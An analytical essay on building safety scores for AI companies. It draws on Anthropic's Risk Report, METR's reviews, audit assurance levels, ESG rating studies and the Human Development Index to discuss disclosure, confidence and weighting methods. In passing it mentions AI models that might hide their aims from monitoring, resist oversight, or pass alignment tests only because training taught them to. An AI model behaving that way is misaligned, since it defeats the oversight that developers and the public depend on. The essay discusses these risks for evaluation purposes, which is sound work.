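Some kinds of disclosure are also safety practices. A company that reports a serious incident can help its competitors prevent the same failure, and a company that tells users how to report flaws may learn of them sooner. A safety score can reward these disclosures without double counting if it scores each one once, in the domain that fits best. There is much less reason to give extra points for general openness.

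Companies sometimes object that openness about security makes attacks easier. Wan and colleagues acknowledge trade-offs but think a company can describe its protections against model theft in enough detail for their index with little or no loss of security. Eight of the 13 companies did so, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

### When the public version looks better

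Even a company that publishes a lot may leave out evidence that would change a reader's mind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, spends more than 60 pages on the risk that the company's models are misaligned, and breaks the argument into eight claims. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its models' use inside the company and lists important limitations. An index that credits companies for describing their monitoring would probably score this document highly.

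METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, read the internal version. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk had probably been low as of July. The reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

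This is one relatively lightweight review of one company. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on a document that Anthropic had written, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text. If anything, these conditions should have favoured the company, which makes the criticism of its monitoring more credible.

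The review also gives a reason not to leave missing evidence out of an average. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that the undisclosed evidence is about as good as the public evidence. In this case it was worse, and the company has the highest score of any frontier developer on Stanford's index.

Missing evidence isn't always a sign of poor practice, though. Wan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protected their models from theft, despite their security commitments to the White House. Some companies disclosed their measures once the Stanford team asked, and may not have had a reason to write them up before. Evidence that a company redacts from the public version of a document is more likely to be unfavourable, although companies also redact for legitimate security reasons.

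METR has had a similar experience with Anthropic's assessment of another risk, that AI could automate AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on this risk in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. For the August report, Anthropic gave METR the private version and extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

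### Stating confidence separately from the score

A single score cannot show these differences in access well. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues proposed showing them with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how rigorous an audit is. They define an audit as an independent organisation's check of a developer's safety and security claims, using deep access to non-public information. At AAL-1, the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. Scrutiny deepens at AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-4, auditors check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if it tries to deceive them.

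An assurance level describes how far people can trust a finding, not whether the finding is favorable. Auditors could establish at a high level that a company's safeguards are poor. An index could therefore print assurance information beside each safety score, such as "60, public documents only" for one company and "50, AAL-3" for another, and let readers decide how much the difference in evidence matters. A government agency choosing a supplier might well prefer the second company.

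If the level were built into the score instead, for example by multiplying every unaudited score by 0.7, the first company would get 42 and fall behind. Readers could not then distinguish it from a company that auditors had examined thoroughly and scored at 42. AI Lab Watch has the same problem because it combines a domain's importance and its visibility to outsiders in one weight.

Audits need the company's cooperation, so an index could not give every company a level above "public documents only". Several companies might agree to take part at once, though. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all joined a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risks from AI agents used inside their own organisations. A company that expects a bad result has a reason to refuse, but readers of the index would then see that nobody had checked its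 claims.

It is also unclear what auditors would check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verification is premature, because companies seldom make standardised claims about safety that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them.

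This objection is stronger for some domains than for others. An auditor can confirm that a board committee exists, that it has the power to stop a release, and that the company ran the tests it described. The auditor would find it much harder to confirm that the company's monitoring would catch a model hiding its aims. The same assurance level would therefore mean more for governance than for existential safety, so an index would do better to report a level for each domain than one for the whole company.

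Cotra also argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Confidential audits are therefore only a partial substitute for publication, because if an auditor publishes only a level, other researchers can't question or learn from the reasoning behind it.

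## What sustainability ratings and the Human Development Index show about weights

AI safety indices are too new, and cover too few companies, for a good statistical study of how much their weights matter. Older scores provide better data. Agencies have rated companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records for investors since the 1980s, and the United Nations has ranked countries by its Human Development Index since 1990.

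### Why sustainability ratings disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared how six ESG rating agencies (KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI) rated the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. A company in Sustainalytics' top tenth could be below average at another agency. Credit ratings, which have a much clearer target (the chance that a borrower defaults), correlate at 0.99.

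The agencies organise their indicators too differently for anyone to compare their weights directly. Berg and colleagues therefore sorted all 709 indicators into 64 topics, such as water, lobbying and product safety, and averaged each agency's indicators within each topic. They used regression to estimate how much weight each agency gave each topic. The estimates explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in each agency's ratings, so they describe what the agencies do reasonably well.

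With these estimates, the researchers could split the gap between two ratings into scope, measurement and weights. An invented company shows how this works. Its scores are in points above or below the average company:

| Topic | Agency P (score × weight) | Agency Q (score × weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour practices | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | −5 × 0.5 = −2.5 |
| Water | −5 × 0.2 = −1 | −5 × 0.5 = −2.5 |
| Lobbying | 20 × 0.2 = 4 | not covered |
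| Total | 9 | −5 |

The gap is 14 points. Scope accounts for 4 of them, because only P covers lobbying. To isolate measurement, the researchers apply a single set of weights, fitted to both agencies' ratings, to the topics that both cover. Suppose these weights are 0.5 for labour practices and 0.4 for water. The agencies differ by 15 points on labour practices and agree on water, so measurement accounts for 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 points. The remaining 2.5 points come from differences in the agencies' own weights.

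Averaged over all 15 pairs of agencies, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for 6%. The shares varied between pairs. Scope made up 81% of the disagreement between KLD and MSCI, which belong to the same company and probably use similar data. Weights had their largest share, 22%, between Sustainalytics and Refinitiv, which both cover most of the topics. The share for weights was −10% between S&P Global and MSCI, because their different weights partly cancelled out their differences in scope. When Berg and colleagues tried another statistical method, scope became as important as measurement, but weights still explained little of the disagreement.

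Rating agencies disagreed even about simple public facts. Their scores for whether a company separates the roles of chairperson and chief executive had a correlation of only 0.59. Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG tended to reach opposite conclusions about lobbying. Evaluators of AI companies will probably disagree at least as much about harder questions, such as how well a company has prepared for losing control of a model.

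Some of the disagreement came from what Berg and colleagues call a rater effect. An agency that scored a company highly on one topic tended to score it highly on others, and this explained about 15% of the variation in topic scores. One possible reason is that analysts specialise in companies rather than topics, so their general opinion of a company affects every score. Another is that some agencies won't give a company a good score on an indicator if the company leaves the matching survey question blank, whatever its practices are.

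Both could happen in the AI Safety Index, where a reviewer may grade the same company in several domains and companies choose whether to answer a survey. Giving each reviewer only one domain would reduce the influence of their overall opinion of a company, but the Future of Life Institute would need more reviewers.

### Why weights mattered so little

The agencies used different weights. KLD gave the most weight to climate risk management, product safety and executive pay, while Moody's ESG gave the most to diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. Similar weights therefore do not explain the low figure of 6%.

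Part of it is arithmetic. Suppose an evaluator replaces the weights w₁ to wₙ with new weights v₁ to vₙ. Both sets add up to 1, so the changes in weight add up to zero, and a company's total changes by:

(v₁ − w₁)(x₁ − x̄) + … + (vₙ − wₙ)(xₙ − x̄)

Here x̄ is the simple average of the company's domain scores. If the company scores the same in every domain, each bracket on the right is zero and the new weights do not change its total. This is why moving from equal weights to 60/20/20 in the earlier example lowered Company A's total but not that of Company B, which scored the same in every domain.

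The rater effect made each company's scores more similar across topics, so changing the weights had less effect on its overall rating. At S&P Global, a tenth of the topics explained 75% of the overall rating. Each agency also spread its weights over dozens of topics, so the effects of different weights could partly cancel out.

The other part of the explanation is how Berg and colleagues defined weights. When an agency ignores lobbying, they count this as a difference in scope, although it could also count as a weight of zero. They keep the two apart because agencies do not collect data on topics outside their scope. Together, differences in scope and weight made up 44% of the disagreement.

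The 6% figure therefore may not apply to an AI safety index with a domain for existential safety. Such an index has perhaps six domains rather than 64 topics, so changing one weight can change the total much more. A company's scores can also differ widely between domains, as Anthropic's do in AI Lab Watch. And people disagree far more about how much weight existential safety should get. Someone who expects advanced AI to threaten human survival might give it most of the total, while a sceptic might give it none.

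However, someone sceptical of existential risk would probably leave out the existential safety domain rather than give it a weight of zero. Neither of the two transparency indices has such a domain, and Berg and colleagues' method would count that as a difference in scope rather than weight. A study of AI indices could therefore find that weights explain little even if the underlying disagreement was about how much existential risk matters. Changing the weights also changes the ranking only if companies have different strengths and weaknesses across domains, and nearly all of them do badly on existential safety.

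Berg and colleagues think rating agencies can legitimately, and perhaps usefully, differ on scope and weights, because investors want different things. They consider disagreement about measurement a bigger problem, since ratings should rest on facts that anyone can check. The same seems true for AI safety. Readers can replace published weights with their own in a few minutes, but they cannot easily tell which of two evaluators judged a company's safeguards correctly.

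### How companies respond to ratings

Disagreement between ratings also weakens their effect on companies, because a company has less reason to take an action that one agency rewards and another ignores. Berg and colleagues warn that executives paid according to one rating may "hit the target" but "miss the point".

There is some evidence that ratings can change what companies do. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied the environmental ratings that KLD issued to guide investors. They expected the strongest response from poorly rated companies, especially those with cheap ways to improve. According to Duurzaam Ondernemen, a Dutch website on sustainable business, the study covered nearly 600 American companies and took advantage of KLD's expansion of the range of companies it rated to help avoid a biased sample. Poorly rated companies later improved their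 environmental performance more than others did. According to Boston College's summary of the study, companies in highly regulated industries were also more likely to improve.

This result is encouraging because it concerns environmental performance, not just the rating. But the evidence is mixed overall. *Board reform versus profits*, by Rowley, Shipilov and Greve, describes the early research on how organisations react to rankings as having divergent findings. Companies can also improve their ratings without improving their performance, by adopting a policy they do not follow or giving a rating agency misleading information.

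AI companies may find it especially easy to improve on paper without changing what they do, because outsiders can see their documents much better than their conduct. A company could add a sentence like Naver's about who makes the final decision to its framework in an afternoon. Giving a risk committee real power to stop a profitable release would cost much more.

A higher weight does not necessarily direct effort to the most important domain, because companies also consider how much effort each point takes. Suppose existential risk mitigation has a weight of 60% and transparency 20%, but a point on existential risk mitigation takes five times as much effort. Effort that earns 10 points on transparency adds 2 points to the total. The same effort earns 2 points on existential risk mitigation, which adds only 1.2. A company that cares only about its score will start with transparency, even though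 transparency has a third of the weight of existential risk mitigation. A minimum score for existential risk mitigation would more reliably get companies to work on it.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose resolving the disagreement among ESG ratings by making all agencies use the same method, because that would fix an imperfect measure in place, invite companies to manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. Their argument applies at least as strongly to AI safety, where evaluators are still working out what to measure. It also gives the Future of Life Institute a reason to revise its indicators, even though revisions make editions harder to compare.

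### The Human Development Index changes its formula

The Human Development Index scores countries, but the debate about its formula shows what can go wrong when an index's designer tries to limit how much a high score in one domain can offset a low score in another. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the index as an alternative to judging progress by income alone. It gives equal weight to three domains: a long and healthy life, knowledge, and a decent standard of living. The indicators are life expectancy at birth, expected and average years of schooling, and national income per person (UNDP, *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes*, 2025).

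UNDP puts each domain on a scale from 0 to 1. Life expectancy scores 0 at 20 years and 1 at 85 years, and income per person scores 0 at $100 and 1 at $75,000. UNDP uses the logarithm of income, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 adds as much to the score as going from $20,000 to $40,000.

Until 2010, UNDP combined the domains with an arithmetic mean. It then switched to a geometric mean:

HDI = (life expectancy score × education score × income score)^(1/3)

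The purpose, as Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, report, was to make the domains imperfect substitutes and so limit offsetting.

### The price of a year of life

Martin Ravallion, then head of research at the World Bank, argued in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) that the new formula greatly reduced the implicit weight on long life in poor countries compared with rich ones. He also argued that most users would not realise this.

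The exchange rate between life expectancy and income follows from the formula. If education stays the same, the index does not change as long as the life expectancy score multiplied by the income score stays the same. One extra year of life expectancy therefore has the same effect on the index as extra yearly income per person of about:

income × ln(income / 100) / (life expectancy − 20)

The next table applies this to an invented poor country and to the figures for Costa Rica and Kuwait in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025). The last column shows, for comparison, an arithmetic mean with the same scales, which makes a year of life worth 10.2% of income in every country.

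| Country | Life expectancy | Income per person | Value of a year of life, geometric mean | Value of a year of life, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented poor country | 60.0 | $1,000 | $58 | $102 |
| Costa Rica | 80.8 | $23,417 | $2,100 | $2,385 |
| Kuwait | 80.4 | $56,612 | $5,940 | $5,766 |

Life expectancy is about the same in Costa Rica and Kuwait, but the Human Development Index formula values an extra year of life nearly three times as much in Kuwait. In one poor country, it values the extra year at only $58. If life expectancy there fell from 60 to 59 while income grew by 7%, the index would rise slightly under a geometric mean but fall under an arithmetic mean.

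The geometric mean has this effect because it rises most when the lowest score improves. In the poor country, the lowest score is income, at 0.35, compared with 0.62 for life expectancy. The change was supposed to stop strong domains from hiding weak ones, and it did, but it also increased the weight on income relative to life expectancy in the countries where both are lowest.

Ravallion also objected that the new index valued schooling at many times its economic return. Under the current formula, an extra year of average schooling in Costa Rica counts as much as about $5,700 of income per person, which is 24% of the country's income and more than twice the value of an extra year of life expectancy. Few people would choose that exchange rate deliberately. It results mostly from the range of each scale, since UNDP measures average schooling over a range of 15 years and life expectancy over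 a range of 65.

*Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (Ravallion, 2010) summarises Francisco Rodríguez's defence of the index as a claim that exchange rates, including the monetary value of life, are irrelevant to it and that calculating them is even "incorrect". Ravallion answered that Rodríguez could hardly call exchange rates irrelevant, since he also criticised the old index for assuming they were constant. Ravallion is right, because any formula that lets income make up for lost years puts a price on life, even if UNDP did not mean it to. A government that used the index to choose between a clinic and a road would be applying that price.

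Part of the result has a better defence. A dollar matters much more to a poor person than to a rich one, so a low price in dollars does not simply mean that life counts for little in the index. Even under the arithmetic mean, a year of life is worth 57 times as much in Kuwait as in the invented country, because average income is 57 times as high. The geometric mean increases the gap to 103 times. Much of the gap comes from using the logarithm of income, which there are good reasons to do. The rest comes from the new formula and is harder to justify.

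Ravallion proposed a different formula, from a family that the economist Satya Chakravarty had developed. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible exchange rates than the Human Development Index but produce less sensible rankings. Anyone building a weighted score therefore has to check both its exchange rates and its rankings.

This dispute is relevant to AI safety scores that use a geometric mean. With equal weights, a company that scores 5 on existential safety and 80 on transparency would gain as much from one more point on existential safety as from about 16 more on transparency. That may suit a builder who is worried about existential risk, but for a company with the scores reversed, the same formula would make a point on transparency worth about 16 times as much as one on existential safety. Because the geometric mean rewards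 improvement most in a company's weakest domain, whichever it is, a builder who thinks one domain matters most still has to give it a higher weight.

Under a geometric mean, measurement errors also matter more when a score is very low. If there are only two domains and an evaluator gives the first company 5 on existential safety when it deserves 10, the error lowers its geometric mean by about 29%. The same error would lower its arithmetic mean by about 6%.

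### Stated weight and real influence

An exchange rate shows what a point is worth, but not which domains decide the ranking. Paruolo and colleagues measure this influence by asking how much less the totals would vary, on average, if everyone had the same score in one domain. In symbols, the influence of domain i on the composite score S is:

influence of i = Var(E[S | xᵢ]) / Var(S)

Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and E[S | xᵢ] is the average total among those with a given score in domain i. Paruolo and colleagues call the whole measure the main effect. When the relationship between the domain score and the total is linear, it equals the square of their correlation. An older measure of effective weight divides the variance of the total among the domains, in shares that add up to 100%, but a share can be negative, which makes it harder to interpret.

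Their example is a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, with equal weights. If the three scores are unrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two each have a variance of 1, publications account for 78% of the variation in the totals, and teaching and administration for 11% each. (The 2011 text gives 1.6% for each of these, but its own formula gives 11%.) The dean meant all three to count equally, but staff who publish a lot will nearly always rank highest.

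The dean could fix this by rescaling the scores to have the same variance. But suppose teaching and administration also have a correlation of 0.7, perhaps because conscientious people do both well. Each then has an influence of 66%, compared with 23% for publications. (Influences can add up to more than 100% when domains are correlated, because holding one fixed also reduces the variation in the others.) A researcher could reasonably complain that publications matter much less than the other two domains, even though all three have equal weights and equal variances.

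Both problems are common in published indices. The Sustainable Society Index, which ranked 151 countries, gave a weight of 2/7 to each of two domains, sustainable use of resources and "sustainable world". The first had an influence of about two-thirds and the second only 9%, because some of the index's domains were negatively correlated. The index's developers discussed the problem with the researchers, and the 2010 edition was considerably better balanced.

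The 2009 Human Development Index gave school enrolment a weight of 11% and income 33%, but each had an influence of roughly 80% on the overall score. Countries that did well on one indicator usually did well on all of them, so Paruolo and colleagues called the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the 2010 version, the three domains had similar influence, as UNDP intended. An arithmetic mean would have produced a similar balance, so the balance was not a benefit of the new formula.

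Index builders can try to choose weights that give each domain the influence they want. For the Sustainable Society Index, making the two domains equally influential would have required weights of 16% and 41% instead of 29% each. For the other four indices the researchers tested this way, achieving the intended influence would have required a negative weight on at least one indicator, so a country or university would have lost points for doing better on it.

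Correcting the weights in this way is often a bad idea, even where it is possible. If every AI company scores between 2 and 8 on existential safety, that domain might need a very large weight to have as much influence as the others. Differences of a few points, which could easily be errors, would then decide which company came first. The correction would also depend on which companies were in the sample, so adding one unusually careful developer could change how much a point counted for all the others.

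It is better to set the weights by how much each domain matters, and publish each domain's influence beside its weight. In an index of seven or nine companies, a correlation is too unreliable to measure influence, because one company can change it a lot. The largest gap each domain can create between two companies' totals, as calculated for AI Lab Watch, is a cruder measure but easier to check.

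## Setting weights for existential risk mitigation, transparency and governance

The indices described so far offer little help to a builder who wants to weight each domain by how much it matters. AI Lab Watch and SaferAI relied on their authors' judgement, and the Future of Life Institute has not explained its equal weights. An index with only three domains (existential risk mitigation, transparency and governance) is small enough that a builder can try each method in turn.

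### Defining the domains

Existential risk mitigation covers what a company does directly to stop its AI from causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards against catastrophic misuse, controls on models that might resist oversight, protection against the theft of model parameters, and thresholds at which the company stops training or release. This domain is broader than the Future of Life Institute's existential safety domain, because the institute puts tests and safety frameworks in other domains.

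Transparency covers what outsiders can learn and verify about a company's models, tests and failures. Governance covers who can make or block a risky decision, whom they answer to, and what happens to staff who object.

Published definitions of such domains can overlap. The Future of Life Institute defines both its governance domain and its information-sharing domain partly by how openly companies share information about safety. But its four governance indicators concern legal structure and whistleblowing, which the governance definition doesn't mention. A reviewer who followed the definition instead of the indicators could reward the same disclosure in both domains.

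To avoid this, a builder can put each practice in the domain where it does most to improve safety, and split it only if evaluators can score the parts separately:

| Practice | Existential risk mitigation | Transparency | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | No points | No points | Can staff take concerns to the board or a regulator without retaliation? |
| Incident reporting | Did the company fix the cause, if the incident could have led to a catastrophe? | Did regulators and the public get a usable account? | Did staff have to tell someone with the power to act? |
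| Public warnings about extreme risk | No points | Points only for evidence about the company's own models | No points |
| Promise to pause development | What triggers the pause, and what must the company then do? | No points | Who can order a pause, and can executives overrule them? |
| Outside testing | What did the testers examine, and did the company act on it? | Did the company publish the results? | Do the testers depend on the company for money? |

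Whistleblower protection could also go under transparency, since it brings information out of the company. This scheme gives no separate points for publishing the policy, unlike the Future of Life Institute's index. Evaluators can't give a high score to a policy they can't read, so a company that keeps its policy secret already loses points in governance.

Public warnings should be scored most strictly because they are so easy to make. The Future of Life Institute has an indicator for whether a company's leaders acknowledge catastrophic risks. But it found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. Companies should therefore earn no points for speeches about the dangers of AI, but they should earn transparency points for reporting that their own model could help a novice make a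 weapon.

A promise to pause involves setting a threshold and giving someone the authority to act on it, and evaluators can score these two practices separately. The institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override its Safety Advisory Group. It also could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Both problems concern authority, so they belong under governance, however good the companies' thresholds are.

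The builder can test for double counting by changing one fact about a hypothetical company and seeing which domain scores change. If adding a staff hotline raises both the governance and transparency scores, two indicators overlap.

### A harm and two ways of preventing it

Existential risk mitigation is named for the harm it aims to prevent, while transparency and governance are largely means of preventing that harm and others. For example, a board's power to block a release matters mainly because it could prevent harmful releases.

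A good question for setting weights is how much safer people would be if a company went from the lowest score to the highest in one domain, compared with the same change in another. Whether preventing extinction is more important than transparency is a poor one, because almost everyone would say yes, and the answer would not show how much a point in either domain is worth.

An index could also score harms and means separately. It would have one row for existential catastrophe, one for other catastrophes and one for everyday harms, and each row would contain scores for direct measures, transparency and governance. If existential catastrophe had 60% of the weight and governance had 30% of each row, the governance of existential risk would make up 18% of the total. People could then argue about which harms matter most without arguing about which practices work. But this design needs nine scores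 per company instead of three, and the governance scores would probably be similar across rows because a company rarely has a different board for each kind of harm. Three domains are probably enough for a first version.

### Equal weights

Equal weights would give each domain 33.3%, so transparency and governance would together receive two-thirds. Merging those two domains would raise existential risk mitigation to 50%, so the weights depend on how the domains are divided, as they do in the Future of Life Institute's index. The OECD warns that equal weights can hide the lack of any empirical basis for the choice. Equal weights are acceptable as a temporary default, but a builder who has thought about how the domains relate can choose better ones.

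### Weights derived from the scores

Principal components analysis finds the combination of domain scores that captures the most variation between companies. Suppose companies that do well on transparency usually do well on governance, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two, and existential risk mitigation has a correlation of 0.2 with each. Under the OECD's usual rules, the builder would keep only one component, which would give weights of about 9% to existential risk mitigation and 45% to each of the other domains.

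Existential risk mitigation gets so little weight only because its scores follow a different pattern. As the OECD explains, the method corrects for overlapping information and does not measure importance. It also needs many more companies than these indices cover. Another statistical method, the unobserved components model, gives less weight to noisier indicators. That could help with measurement error, but it would penalise a domain for being hard to measure, as AI Lab Watch's use of signal does.

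The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each company the weights that maximize its score. That score is the company's weighted total divided by the highest total any company would get with the same weights. In the first example, company A scores 20 on existential risk mitigation, 90 on transparency and 70 on governance, and company B scores 50 on each. The two companies tie under this method, because A gets 90/90, or 1, with all the weight on transparency, and B gets 50/50, or 1, with all the weight on existential risk mitigation. They still tie if every domain must have at least 20% of the weight.

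The OECD got the same result with its data on technological achievement, where Finland, the United States and Sweden all scored 1. With this method, nobody can complain that the weights are unfair, but a company could give existential risk a weight of zero, which defeats the purpose of a safety score. The method is more useful as a check, because a company that trails even under the weights that favour it most can't attribute its low score to them.

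### Weights from expected harm

Risk managers often rank risks by expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. The international standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to put effort into reducing risks in proportion to expected harm, according to Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. For a safety index, the builder also has to estimate how much a company's practices reduce each harm:

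harm prevented by domain i = Σ (probability of harm h × severity of h × share of h that domain i prevents)

The sum covers every harm h that the index counts. The share is the fraction by which a harm falls when a company goes from the lowest score in the domain to the highest. A domain's weight is the harm it prevents divided by the total harm that all three domains prevent.

In an invented example, an existential catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as all the other harm expected from AI. The best direct mitigation reduces existential risk by 20% but doesn't reduce the other harm. The best governance reduces both by 10%. The best transparency reduces existential risk by 5% and the other harm by 10%.

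If the probability of an existential catastrophe is 5%, the expected harm from it is 0.05 × 100 = 5, compared with 1 for everything else. Direct mitigation prevents 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit of harm, governance prevents 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and transparency prevents 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. Dividing each by the total of 1.95 gives weights of 51%, 31% and 18%. Other assumptions give these weights, rounded to whole percentages:

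| Assumption about existential catastrophe | Existential risk mitigation | Transparency | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Probability 0.2% | 15% | 41% | 44% |
| Probability 0.5% | 27% | 33% | 40% |
| Probability 5% | 51% | 18% | 31% |
| Probability 70% | 57% | 15% | 29% |
| Probability 5%, but direct mitigation prevents only 5% of it | 21% | 29% | 50% |

The weight on existential risk mitigation rises quickly when the probability of existential catastrophe is low, then levels off. Raising that probability from 5% to 70% adds less than six percentage points to the weight, because governance and transparency also help to prevent existential catastrophes and so become more valuable too. Two people who disagree about whether the risk is 5% or 70% should therefore choose almost the same weights if they agree about how well each practice works. The weight depends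 much more on the effectiveness of direct mitigation. If direct mitigation prevents 5% of existential risk instead of 20%, its weight falls from 51% to 21%.

Severity can matter as much as probability. A builder who counts the loss of all future generations might treat an existential catastrophe as 10,000 times as bad as the other harm instead of 100 times. Even a 0.2% probability would then justify a weight of 56% on existential risk mitigation. How much worse to rate the catastrophe is mostly an ethical judgement, so a survey of AI researchers can't settle it.

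In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over three rounds, in which the experts could read one another's reasons anonymously and revise their answers. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% if organisations and governments took no further measures, and at about 12% if they made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk. For misaligned AI, the chance fell from about 17% to 9%.

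A builder could not use these numbers directly in the formula. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. The pragmatic efforts included actions by governments as well as companies, and the experts did not say which measures would work. Saeri and colleagues point out that the larger risks may have fallen more simply because they started higher.

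Despite these gaps, I would start with expected harm because readers can challenge each assumption separately. 

The other methods mostly combine probability, severity and effectiveness into a single judgement.

### Dividing 100 points

In the method the OECD calls budget allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the domains, and the builder averages the results. The method is quick and easy to explain, and it works for up to about ten or twelve items, so three domains are few enough.

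Choosing the experts is harder. The OECD recommends people who know the whole subject over specialists in one part of it, so experts on biodiversity, rather than experts on birds, should set the weights for a biodiversity index. In an index of AI developers, researchers who study how to control AI might favour existential risk mitigation, and lawyers might favour governance. For the broadest choices, such as how to weigh the economy against the environment, the OECD suggests treating ordinary voters as the experts.

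Experts may also give points for urgency instead of importance. Nearly every company does badly on existential safety, so an expert might give it 70 points because companies neglect it, then fewer once they improve. That may suit an index meant to influence companies, but the builder should tell the experts whether to judge urgency or importance.

Asking experts to choose between whole companies can test whether the points they give each domain match their judgments. In conjoint analysis, people rank several invented cases, and the builder works out the weights from their rankings. Suppose company A scores 20 on existential risk mitigation, 90 on transparency and 70 on governance, while company B scores 50 on all three. If transparency and governance have equal weights, an expert who considers B safer must give existential risk mitigation more than half the total weight. If the same expert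 gave it only 40 points, the two answers conflict. The OECD warns that a full conjoint analysis needs a large sample, but a few such choices would be a useful check on a small panel's points.

### Comparing the domains in pairs

The analytic hierarchy process asks each expert to compare two domains at a time, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (nine times as important). Suppose a reviewer judges existential risk mitigation three times as important as transparency and twice as important as governance, and judges governance twice as important as transparency. Each row of the next table compares one domain with all three:

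| | Existential risk mitigation | Transparency | Governance | Cube root of the row's product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk mitigation | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.817 | 54% |
| Transparency | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.550 | 16% |
| Governance | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1.000 | 30% |

Each domain's weight is its cube root divided by the sum of all three cube roots, 3.367. With three domains, this shortcut gives exactly the same weights as the standard method, which uses the table's main eigenvector.

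The reviewer's answers are slightly inconsistent. The reviewer rated existential risk mitigation three times as important as transparency and twice as important as governance, which implies that governance is 1.5 times as important as transparency, but the reviewer rated it twice as important. The method spreads this inconsistency over all three comparisons. In the final weights, existential risk mitigation counts 3.3 times as much as transparency and 1.8 times as much as governance, and governance counts 1.8 times as much as transparency.

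To measure the inconsistency, the builder multiplies each entry in a row by the weight of its column and adds the results. For the top row, this gives 1 × 0.540 + 3 × 0.163 + 2 × 0.297 = 1.624. Dividing by the row's own weight of 0.540 gives about 3.009, which would be exactly 3 if the answers were perfectly consistent. The consistency ratio is then:

((3.009 − 3) / 2) / 0.58 ≈ 0.01

The 2 is the number of domains minus one, and 0.58 is the average result of the same calculation for random answers about three items. The OECD gives 0.1 as the usual limit for the ratio, although some researchers accept 0.2. If a reviewer considered existential risk mitigation three times as important as transparency, transparency twice as important as governance, and governance twice as important as existential risk mitigation, the ratio would be about 0.63, and the builder should ask the reviewer to reconsider.

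A low ratio means only that one person's answers agree with one another. It does not show whether the answers are right, whether other reviewers agree, or whether the reviewer understood the question. If the reviewer reversed every answer, transparency would get 54% and existential risk mitigation 16%, with the same ratio. The check is also weak with three domains, because any two answers imply the third, which leaves only one redundant comparison.

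More domains would provide a better check but take more work. Six domains need 15 comparisons, and the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators would need 666. The scale also stops at 9, so a reviewer who thinks existential risk mitigation is 100 times as important as each of the other two domains can give it a weight of only 82%.

Pairwise comparison is worth using if it makes reviewers think harder about each trade-off, but the calculation adds no evidence about AI. Weights such as 54%, 16% and 30% look more precise than the rough judgements they are calculated from.

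### Letting the public or the reader choose

Voters have a good claim to help decide how much weight society puts on preventing extinction. The OECD notes that polls usually ask how concerned people are about an issue, because dividing 100 points among issues is harder. But concern doesn't measure how well a company's practices work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found in a May and June 2026 survey that the public put the chance of an AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 35%. The median expert put it at 62%. Whoever builds the score could ask the public how bad different harms would be, and ask experts how likely those harms are and how well companies' practices work.

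Adjustable weights, like those AI Lab Watch offered, let readers decide how much each domain counts. They suit people who already have a view, but most readers will use the default weights, so the scorecard's builder still has to justify them.

### When experts disagree

Suppose one reviewer wants weights of 80/10/10 for existential risk mitigation, transparency and governance, and another wants 20/40/40. Their average is 50/25/25, which neither of them supports. With the first reviewer's weights, Company A scores 32 and Company B scores 50. With the second reviewer's, A scores 68 and B still scores 50. The average weights tie the companies at 50, although each reviewer's own weights put a different company 18 points ahead.

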